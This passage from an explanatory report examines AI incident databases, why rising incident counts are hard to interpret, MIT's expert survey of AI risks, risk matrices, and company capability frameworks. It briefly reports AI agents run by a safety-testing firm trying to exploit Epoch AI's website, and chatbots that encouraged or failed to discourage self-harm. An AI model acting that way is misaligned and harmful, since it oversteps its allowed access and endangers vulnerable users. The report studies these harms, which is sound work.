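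The lowest level, "Negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so a large block in that colour does not mean that many people suffered trivial injuries. The scale now covers 13 types of harm, but the pilot tested only 10. Some of the additions (psychological harm, damage to people's ability to know what is true, and child sexual exploitation) seem especially hard to grade from a news report.

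### Looking up one record

A job applicant who never heard back from PayPal could search the AIID for the company's name and find Incident 1575, "Eightfold AI Hiring Tools Allegedly Secretly Scored Job Applicants for Employers". The page, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1575*, has the label "Responded" near the top, followed by a short description. Two applicants in California have filed a proposed class action against Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software. They allege that it secretly gathered personal data, wrote reports on candidates and scored them, without the notice or the chance to dispute errors that the law requires. The full description, in AI Incident Database's *Eightfold AI*, adds that employers including PayPal and Microsoft received the rankings, and that both applicants say the software evaluated them and the employers rejected them or did not take them further. The record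 has three reports attached.

This is good for one paragraph. She learns that software may have scored her application, which she might never have suspected, and she learns the name of the company that makes it. The story is about people in her position. She can see from the words "allegedly" and "reportedly" that nobody has proved it, and she can open the reports to check.

Two details could mislead her. The incident is dated 20 January 2026, but National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026) confirms that this is the day the applicants sued, so any scoring happened earlier. AIID editors use the date of a lawsuit when they cannot establish when the harm began, which is sensible for a catalogue but not obvious to a visitor. The word "Responded" may also suggest that Eightfold has dealt with the problem. The AIID counts any concrete action that somebody takes because of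 an incident as a response, including an investigation or a lawsuit.

The description also leaves out most of what she would want to know next:

- **The company's answer.** Eightfold disputes the claims, as Kulp reports in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool used by Microsoft* (2026).
- **The cause.** According to the complaint, the software gives candidates a "likelihood of success" score from 0 to 5. The description doesn't mention the scale or explain what raises or lowers a score.
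- **The outcome.** The suit was still pending in February 2026, when National Law Review described it. The record gives no sign of when a ruling might come.
- **How common it is.** Two people brought the suit. The record contains no estimate of how many others the software scored, or how often a low score led to a rejection.
- **What to do.** The suit relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American law that lets people see and dispute certain reports about them. A court has yet to decide whether it covers these scores, but its name would at least give her something to look up.

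The OECD's entry on the same case, *Eightfold AI Sued for Secretly Profiling Job Applicants with AI* (2026), is better on that last point because its summary names the Act. It is also dated 21 January, one day after the applicants sued, whereas the AIID added its record some time between May and July. But the OECD's machine-written reason for the label drops the word "allegedly" and treats the secret scoring as a fact, so the AIID's human-written version is safer to quote.

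### Who can report, and who will see the reports

Anyone can submit a case to the AIID, and the organisers credit "Anonymous" with 156 new incidents. But the form asks for the web address and text of a source, so a job-seeker with only a rejection email would first have to make the story public. They may not want to accuse an employer openly. Atherton and McGregor allow a first-hand social media post if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it. AIAAIC's form is easier for job-seekers because they can describe the event in their own words and AIAAIC promises to keep submissions in strict confidence, though it asks for a real name and an email address. The OECD was still developing a public submission process when it described its method in 2025.

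Some companies now also have a legal duty to report incidents, but the public will see little of what they send. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) noted that the EU AI Act requires reports of "serious" incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, so discriminatory hiring could qualify. The duty falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems, who normally have 15 days to report. EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027, so few of these reports are likely to exist yet. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act does not require either set of reports to be published, and it obliges authorities to protect confidential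 business information.

In October 2026 the Council of the EU backed a proposal for national entry points for reports of cybersecurity and data incidents, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). An entry point gives companies one place to send their reports, but the public cannot read them there.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose systems, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. One example is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A biased hiring tool would not normally qualify. Members of the public can also report such incidents, but the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office must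 combine the information in an annual report, with names removed.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to notify the state of a safety incident within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the notices and issue annual reports. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet produced any reports.

Annual totals may help legislators, but they cannot become records in the AIID because each record needs a public account of a specific event. The database still depends on journalists, courts and organisations that choose to publish such accounts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, published one in November 2026 after AI agents run by a safety-testing firm had tried to exploit its website. The AIID now lists the event as Incident 1828. Epoch AI did not name the models because it had not verified which ones were involved.

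## What can a reader conclude from the number of recorded incidents?

Most people who encounter the incident databases see them as a chart. The AIID recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, after staying under 100 a year until 2022. The OECD's monitor peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI, includes both sets of figures, and other publishers take them from there. A reader can conclude that the public record of AI harm is growing quickly, but the charts don't show whether AI has become more dangerous to use.

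### Four readings of the same rise

Publishers have interpreted these numbers differently. Zero Hedge's *AI Content 'Incidents' Skyrocket* describes a "staggering boom" in the OECD's data, from about 50 incidents a month in early 2020 to nearly 500 in January 2026. The United Nations University cites the rise in AIID incidents as a sign that trust in AI is not keeping pace with its abilities. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the rise to the wider use of AI. The public page of the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news".

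Help Net Security's explanation is plausible, but the count can't confirm either it or Zero Hedge's alarm. Our World in Data is more careful in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). Next to its chart of the AIID's figures, it explains that they rely on media reports, that the true number is probably higher, and that totals for past years keep changing. The title is less accurate, because the AIID collects harms and near harms, not controversies.

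### Three things in one number

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things: how likely people are to notice and report a harm, how much they use AI, and how often a use causes harm. They call the amount of use "exposure", meaning the opportunity for harm to occur. As a simple formula:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

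The number of incidents recorded in the AIID rose 55%, from 233 to 362. Nobody has a single figure for all uses of AI, but if use had doubled over the same year and reporting had not changed, recorded incidents per use would have fallen by 22%. In that case, the count would have risen even though each use had become safer. Other assumptions give different results, and a reader can't tell from the count which assumptions are right.

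| Hypothetical change in use | Hypothetical change in the share of harms recorded | What happened to harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Rose by 55% |
| Doubled | None | Fell by 22% |
| None | Rose by 55% | No change |
| Doubled | Fell by half | Rose by 55% |

The share of harms that a database records depends partly on the people who run it. In spring 2026, Atherton, the AIID editor, searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases that the database had missed. Among other cases, Atherton found fake medical advertisements in Croatia from 2024, which now count towards that year. Because some incidents are added late, the most recent year is likely to be the least complete. Such searches also affect how many records are added each quarter. The AIID added 109 records from February to April 2026 and 148 in the next three months, and Atherton's Kosovo records alone equal more than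 a third of that increase of 39.

The OECD's long-term trend may partly reflect a change in how its monitor identifies incidents. The monitor used older machine-learning methods until November 2024 and has used language models since then. The OECD is relabelling the earlier records with the new method, but until it finishes, the change could affect any trend line that runs from 2020 to 2026, such as Zero Hedge's.

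### One record, one victim or 20,000

A chart also counts every incident as one, however much harm it caused. Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database is the bus crash in Toyooka, which hurt nobody. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan, in which prosecutors say a gang used voice-cloning software to defraud more than 20,000 people of about US$28 million.

The OECD's entries vary just as much. In February 2026, the monitor listed the decision by Block, a payments company, to lay off more than 4,000 people because of AI as one incident. It listed the dismissal of a single graphic designer in Italy, which a court had ruled lawful, as another. On one day it added two entries about South Korea's campaign against AI-generated fake news before local elections, one as a hazard and the other as an incident.

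The OECD's monitor records both incidents and hazards, which could plausibly cause harm but have not done so. For example, it lists Tesla's plan to bring robotaxis to Europe as a hazard. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the monitor, it held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so more than a third of its records were hazards. Readers of any chart based on the monitor need to check whether it combines the two.

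### Is a share of the news any better?

The OECD's incident monitor lets visitors switch its chart from the number of incidents and hazards to their percentage of all AI events in the news, which is a reasonable way to allow for the press's growing interest in AI. The monitor held about 13,664 incidents and hazards in late February 2026 and about 17,629 by mid-September, and on both dates the OECD told visitors that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news.

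But the share of AI news that concerns harm does not measure how often AI causes harm. Suppose 10 of 100 news events about AI concern harm in one month, and 15 of 200 do in the next. The share falls from 10% to 7.5%, although the number of harmful events rises by half. The total also includes other AI news, such as product launches, share prices and elections, none of which measures how much people use AI. A month with more product launches would lower the share even if every chatbot and self-driving car worked exactly as it had the month before.

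Readers need the same care when they use shares of coverage to compare one kind of harm with another. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and measures each theme's share of the coverage over time. The subjects it tracks include synthetic media (images, sound and video made with AI), child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. The analysis finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns of coverage.

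"Declining" here means making up a smaller share of all incidents. Suppose a theme accounts for 40 of 200 incidents a month, or 20%. If it grows to 60 while the total grows to 400, its share drops to 15%, even though there are 20 more such incidents a month. The analysis helps show where journalists' attention has moved, but a parent who learned that coverage of some danger to children was declining in this sense could not conclude that children were safer from it.

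### Which harms become news

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm and recognise that AI played a part. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Derek Mobley's complaint against Workday passed all these filters because he suspected software and sued. If a rejected applicant assumes that a human made the decision, the case fails the first filter.

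Losses compound across stages. As an illustration, if 80% of cases passed each of six stages, about 26% would reach the database. If half passed each one, fewer than 2% would. Modest obstacles can therefore keep most cases of one kind out of the database while leaving another kind well covered.

Sudden, dramatic harms are the most likely to be recorded, especially when they involve a consumer product and an English-speaking victim who can attract attention. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of an American chatbot whose shocking reply goes viral. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring program in a country where English is not the main language. It marks down residents of certain postcodes for years, but no one can afford to sue and no journalist notices. The lender eventually replaces the program without anyone having identified the pattern.

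This makes trends for particular harms hard to interpret. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) uses AIID records sorted by MIT's incident tracker. Reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025. That fall doesn't show that hiring software became fairer, because discrimination often shows up only in statistics about thousands of applicants, and each rejection looks ordinary. Simon Mylius, who works on the tracker, told Booth that privacy problems and the erosion of rights are less obvious in any single incident but add up to significant harm.

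The number of recorded incidents also depends on which languages a database covers. Stanford HAI notes that the AIID leans towards English-language media and highly visible events, whereas the OECD's monitor collects news in many languages. Atherton's Balkan searches show what an English-language record can miss. Scammers reuse the same kind of fake advertisement in different countries, but each time they feature someone familiar to local people. In Albania, an emergency doctor appeared to recommend a miracle cream. Few editors abroad would recognise him or think the story worth running.

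A rise in recorded incidents doesn't reliably show how much the real number has grown, because press interest in AI has changed, and so has the time editors spend looking for old cases. If a database captured the same share of cases every year, say one in 50, its total would be far too low, but its count would still rise by the right proportion.

### A narrower question

More records won't separate the three factors, because the AIID combines cars, chatbots, face recognition and fake videos, which have no common unit of use. Mengesha and colleagues, including AIID editor Sean McGregor, instead start with a precise question that must state the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event that counts as harm, and the timeframe.

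One example of a precise question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage self-driving vehicles had per million miles on American public roads in 2024 and in 2025. "Are robotaxis getting worse?" is less precise because people have to choose their own meaning of "worse".

The researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately. They prefer a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, they combine partial sources, and if that isn't possible, they ask experts for a plausible range. If the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts can't agree, they give no estimate. This is a sensible rule, though readers can easily mistake a missing number for a zero.

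Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use. The direction in which this rate and exposure have moved decides the label:

| Exposure | Harm per use | Label | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising or flat | Rising | Escalating | Urgent attention |
| Rising | Falling or flat | Mitigating | Close monitoring |
| Falling | Rising or flat | Concentrating | Protection for those still exposed |
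| Falling or flat | Falling | Receding | Continue what works |

If they can't establish either trend with enough confidence, the answer is "unclassifiable".

For self-driving vehicles, the evidence is unusually good because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose faster, from an estimated 57 million to 187 million miles. Crashes therefore fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, which puts self-driving vehicles in the "Mitigating" category. The mileage is less certain than the crash count because it comes from an industry association and from milestones that Waymo, the largest operator, announced. These figures also don't compare robotaxis with human drivers.

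### Chatbots and self-harm

The main case study has much weaker data. It concerns the number of conversations, in 2024 and in 2025, in which an American user sought support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A bad reply counts whether or not anyone came to physical harm afterwards.

Mengesha and colleagues first used a language model to search the AIID. The model found two matching records for 2024, both about individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. It also estimated how many events each record represented, which came to between 10,014 and 110,025 events for the 12 records from 2025.

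The gap exists because the 12 records describe very different things. Six are individual cases, and three are safety tests in which chatbots gave bad replies. The other three describe general patterns, and two of these account for nearly all of the total. One concerns OpenAI's statement about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other is an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms including suicide.

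An ordinary chart would count the 12 records as 12 incidents. The larger figure is not a reliable count either, because its upper end is 11 times its lower end and OpenAI's statement is about how many users were in distress, not how often the chatbot answered them badly.

The OECD's monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. A chart of these raw matches would show a nearly tenfold increase, but after the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

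Since neither database could supply a realistic total, the researchers built one from other published figures:

1. **Users.** They combined figures on ChatGPT's users with its share of web traffic among chatbots. By their estimate, weekly chatbot users in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Exposure.** OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to all chatbots in both years, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
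3. **Harm.** OpenAI had also published test results for its models. From these, the researchers estimated that about 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million bad replies in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so harm per conversation fell by roughly 45%. The final classification is "Mitigating", with medium confidence.

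To test how firm that label was, they allowed the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values from those ranges and classified each result. "Mitigating" was the most likely label, with 58.6% of the weight, but it is far from secure, since "unclassifiable" received 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

These percentages also depend on the basic assumptions being correct. The whole improvement is based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, whose results the researchers extended to competing products. That extrapolation became riskier over the period as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, the next largest product. The calculation also treats all ages alike, although most of the widely reported suicides blamed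 on chatbots involve teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate studies of teenagers and of companion apps, where the trend could differ.

The researchers estimate that the number of bad replies rose by about two thirds, so a parent who saw the label "mitigating" on a public dashboard could easily be misled into thinking the problem was shrinking. They warn that the label does not indicate the absolute scale of harm and that people should always read it alongside the estimates. They designed the method for professionals, after consulting 42 people who work on AI risk and safety. Each question takes one or two hours to answer.

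The method often can't classify deliberate harm. AI-assisted cyberattacks on financial firms and deepfake scams were both "unclassifiable" because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks usually go unreported. The researchers could classify voice-cloning fraud, but only by measuring exposure as the number of people scammers could target. The number of people who actually get such calls, which a victim would want to know, is missing.

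### Why the editors still collect news

Atherton accepts much of this criticism. He told Booth that the rise in incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny, and that all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of what people experience. But he maintains that news is among the best public sources on AI's harms for now. This is a strong reply as long as most of the incident reports that companies must send to authorities remain confidential. News also gives details that a survey lacks, such as how a scam worked and which product the scammer used. However, more than a third of incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer.

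Mengesha and colleagues similarly use the databases to set a minimum, reasoning that the true amount of harm can't be lower than what is on record. Strictly, this holds only if the records are true and count each event once, but the AIID includes unproven allegations and the OECD's monitor contains duplicates. The researchers respond that so much harm goes unreported that even an inflated count is probably a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm.

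News reports become a less reliable measure of a harm once it is common. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour in January 2026, too many for newspapers to report individually. For harms as widespread as sexual deepfakes, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and platform data. Without them, a fall in recorded incidents might only mean that journalists no longer find such images newsworthy.

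## How do tools show how likely and how serious a risk is?

Records of past incidents can't show how likely a harm is, so some tools use expert judgement instead. The main example is a survey in which 272 experts rated the 24 types of risk in MIT's catalogue. MIT publishes the results as rankings, percentages and interactive charts.

### What MIT asked its experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The study ran from September to November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey.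 The other participants came through an open sign-up form and professional networks.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. About four fifths of their participants were from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

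For each risk, the experts shared out 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. An expert who was sure of minor harm would put all 100 points there, and one who was unsure would spread them. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, defines the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
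|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or collapse of privacy across a society |
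| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached. "Catastrophic" can therefore mean more than a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion in which nobody dies. A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level, because the team raised the lower limit for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion without filling the gap. They raised it because some risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year.

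The experts rated severity under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team didn't specify those efforts, so experts may have imagined different ones.

### Which risks ranked highest

The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception or weapons design. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems.

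| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order means little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10%, including two that are not in the table: environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

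The order changed when all the experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 26.8% of them. Overreliance and unsafe use, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. A parent worried about a companion app would get a different impression from each list.

The experts agreed more on who is exposed than on how bad the harm could be. They rated AI users and people affected by AI decisions as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Their average expectations of severity clustered around "substantial", but they differed sharply over how many points to give to catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no track record, such as AI pursuing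 its own goals. Some argued that AI has no true goals, while others thought this harm was unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic".

The published ranges don't show this disagreement. For weapons and cyberattacks, the average is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15.1% to 27.5%. That interval describes how precisely the survey measured average opinion. Individual experts' estimates and the true figure could both be far outside it.

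One participant found the survey vague about what it was comparing harm with. For example, a common formula for estimating kidney function overestimates it in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. Researchers could count all the resulting deaths, or only those that the best alternative test would have prevented.

### Reading the heatmap and the scatterplot

In MIT's heatmap, each row is a risk, each column is a level of harm, and a stronger colour means a higher probability. A figure of 20% under "catastrophic" means the experts gave that level an average of 20 of their 100 points. That could mean they all gave it 20, or that a fifth of them gave it 100 and the rest gave it nothing. MIT's *Severity & Concern*, the page that introduces the charts, wrongly describes the figure as the percentage of expert responses at each level. A reader who relied on that description would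 think a fifth of the experts predicted a catastrophe.

Each circle in the scatterplot is a risk. Risks further to the right have a higher average severity, and risks further up have a higher chance of causing at least "substantial" harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives the example of a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five severity levels. Its average severity is (0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55, and its chance of causing at least "substantial" harm is 30% + 15% + 5% = 50%. MIT FutureTech tells readers that risks in the upper right need immediate attention.

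This advice can mislead because the severity levels are not evenly spaced. Moving from "substantial" to "catastrophic" adds two points to the score but multiplies the financial loss by at least 1,000. For example, one risk might be certain to cause a substantial loss, while another has a 60% chance of a negligible loss and a 40% chance of a catastrophic one. The first has an average severity of 3.0 and a height of 100%. The second has an average severity of 2.6 and a height of 40%, so it appears lower and further left. Yet the second risk's expected loss (loss multiplied by probability) is at least $40 billion, compared with at most $100 million for the first. The heatmap is safer here because the 40% would stand out in its last column.

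### What is wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, usually coloured from green to red. Organisations use it to decide which risks to deal with first. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends matrices, partly because they are easy to use, to companies trying to build AI with general, human-level abilities. It also warns that ratings depend on how finely people divide a risk. For example, fraud might be red as a single entry, but if it is split into ten particular scams, each might be green.

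*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a matrix for general-purpose AI in which users score a risk's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5, then multiply the two scores. In its example, a likelihood of 1 means a chance below 1%, and a likelihood of 5 means a chance above 90%. A severity of 1 means a mild inconvenience, and a severity of 5 means a death or a loss of more than $10 million. An almost certain inconvenience (5 × 1) therefore gets the same score as a small chance of a death (1 × 5).

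*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. For example, a two-by-two grid might measure likelihood and severity from 0 to 1, split each at 0.5, and rate a risk "low" if both are below 0.5, "medium" if only one is above, and "high" if both are above. A risk with likelihood 0.49 and severity 0.49 is then "low", with an expected loss of 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.240. A risk with likelihood 0.51 and severity 0.10 is "medium", though its expected loss is only 0.051, about a fifth as large.

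Such errors can become systematic when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, as they often are. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's argument, which assumes that likelihood falls steadily as severity rises. If the two always add up to 0.75, every "low" risk has both values between 0.25 and 0.5, so its expected loss is at least 0.125. Every "medium" risk has one value above 0.5 and the other below 0.25, so its expected loss is less than 0.125. Anyone who used the grid to decide whether a "low" or a "medium" risk was greater would be wrong every time, while a coin toss would be right half the time.

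To test how much this matters in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues used Canadian data to place 12 infections that can spread through donated blood on a matrix. The largest risk in the "low" category was about 1,000 times the smallest. But no smaller risk was placed in a higher category than a larger one until the researchers added generated cases that followed the same pattern as the real data. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions, but not letting the colours determine them.

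Even a well-designed matrix is hard for the public to use. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments in which 2,699 UK adults saw hypothetical flood risks in a matrix or a short text. Each step in likelihood or impact was about five times the one before. In the first experiment, people could usually read off a risk's position, averaging nearly 7 out of 8 on basic questions. They did much worse on questions that required comparison, such as which of two measures had reduced a risk more. People with a standard matrix averaged 7.6 out of 18, not significantly higher than the 7.2 of those who had only text.

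In the second experiment, people who saw axes labeled 1, 5, 25, 125, 625 scored an average of 10.4 out of 18, while those who saw 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 averaged 7.6. MIT also numbers its severity levels from 1 to 5 although the harms grow much faster than that, so labels that show how fast they grow might help its readers too.

### Words, counts and pictures

People understand words such as "likely" differently, though these words seem friendlier than numbers. Much of the evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, which uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people to put numbers on such terms in sentences from an IPCC report. Their answers differed significantly from the official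 meanings, even when they had the definitions.

Budescu, Por and colleagues extended this research to 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended. Adding numbers raised this to 40%, so most people still misinterpreted them. Most people underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. Budescu (2016) suggested that IPCC authors give a narrower range where the evidence allows it, such as "Likely (65%–75%)".

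Specialists also differ on what "likely" means. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. Official scales define it differently too. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–100% for the IPCC, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO.

Percentages can also be hard to interpret, especially when one probability depends on another. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. Its software catches 90% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Few people can work out from these percentages how likely a flagged student is to be innocent. Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases, make this easier. The software flags 90 AI essays and 45 human ones, so 45 of the 135 flagged students, or one in three, are innocent.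 In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 24% of people given natural frequencies solved such problems, compared with 4% of those given percentages or other probabilities.

Counts are easiest to compare when they share the same total. Sutherland and colleagues note that more people misjudge which of two risks is larger when they are written as "1 in 100" and "1 in 500" than when both are out of 500. An icon array shows the count as a picture, for example as 100 small figures with the affected ones in a different colour. In 2009 Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gerd Gigerenzer found that icon arrays helped people, including those who were weak with numbers, judge how much a medical treatment reduced a risk.

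MIT's charts of the survey use percentages, averages and colours, but not natural frequencies or icon arrays. The catalogues and incident databases mostly give no probabilities. An icon array would suit a harm that researchers can count, such as wrongly flagged essays. It would be less suitable for a global catastrophe, because colouring in 21 of 100 figures might suggest that the probability came from counting real cases.

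### Numbers for risks without a track record

A 20% chance of rain is based on many earlier days with similar weather. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so experts' percentages express how strongly they believe one will happen. The argument for giving numbers anyway is that people have to make decisions before such a record exists. Saeri and colleagues argue that governments and companies need to compare risks to use their limited resources well. Describing risks in words also involves guesswork, since one expert may use "likely" to mean 50% and another may use it to mean 90%.

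Saeri and colleagues accept that their percentages summarise belief, although a figure such as 21.5% looks like a measurement. They also accept that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. They note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Definitions explain part of that gap, because one tournament set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, not 1 million.

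These cautions are easy to miss. The first takeaway in MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, is that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The next sentence attributes these probabilities to the experts' judgement, but the warning that they are not measured frequencies is in a footnote to the full paper.

Numbers are still worth giving if readers can see how uncertain they are. Wilson and colleagues suggest giving a range, such as 25% to 50% instead of 40%, and comparing it to something familiar. For example, 25% is the chance of getting two heads in two coin tosses, and 50% is the chance of getting a head in one. They also recommend stating whether the knowledge behind an estimate is strong, moderate or weak. MIT could apply this to its survey by showing the spread of individual answers next to each average,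 and marking the knowledge as weak for risks that have never happened.

Few documents about AI products show how likely and how serious a risk is. Wilson and colleagues discuss four designs for AI impact cards, which are short summaries of what a system is for and how it could affect people. Three of the designs call for information about risk but give very little guidance on how to describe it. The fourth, based on the EU AI Act, includes likelihood and severity but has little information on how uncertain they are. The research behind such cards often leaves out uncertainty too. In the studies of hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed, 75% of results had no estimate of how much they might vary. They have proposed their own report card but have not yet tested whether it helps readers.

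### What companies' capability levels mean

AI companies' safety frameworks instead use levels to link what a model can do to the precautions the company should take. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could open new ones. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

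Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 3 calls for stronger protection against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first applied Level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed this protection, though it had not confirmed the need.

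These levels describe how capable a model is, but outsiders can easily mistake them for danger ratings, like the bands in a pollen forecast. A "High" model with effective safeguards may be safer to release than a less capable model with none. A model could also give bad advice about medicines or rank job applicants unfairly without coming near any of these thresholds.

The frameworks also change. OpenAI's 2025 version dropped the "Low" and "Medium" levels, and Time reported in 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge. Saeri and colleagues cite that report as an example of how self-regulation may fail. They also cite a 2025 analysis in which Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee any particular safeguards. Anyone who sees a level in a news story therefore needs to know which version of the framework it comes from and what the company did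 when the model reached it.

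## Do the risk categories in laws and standards make sense to the public?

The risk tiers in the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, are law, unlike the capability levels that a company sets for itself and can rewrite. The European Commission, which proposed the Act, explains it with a pyramid of four coloured layers. Many lawyers and academics have reproduced the pyramid, so it is probably the version of the Act that most people see first.

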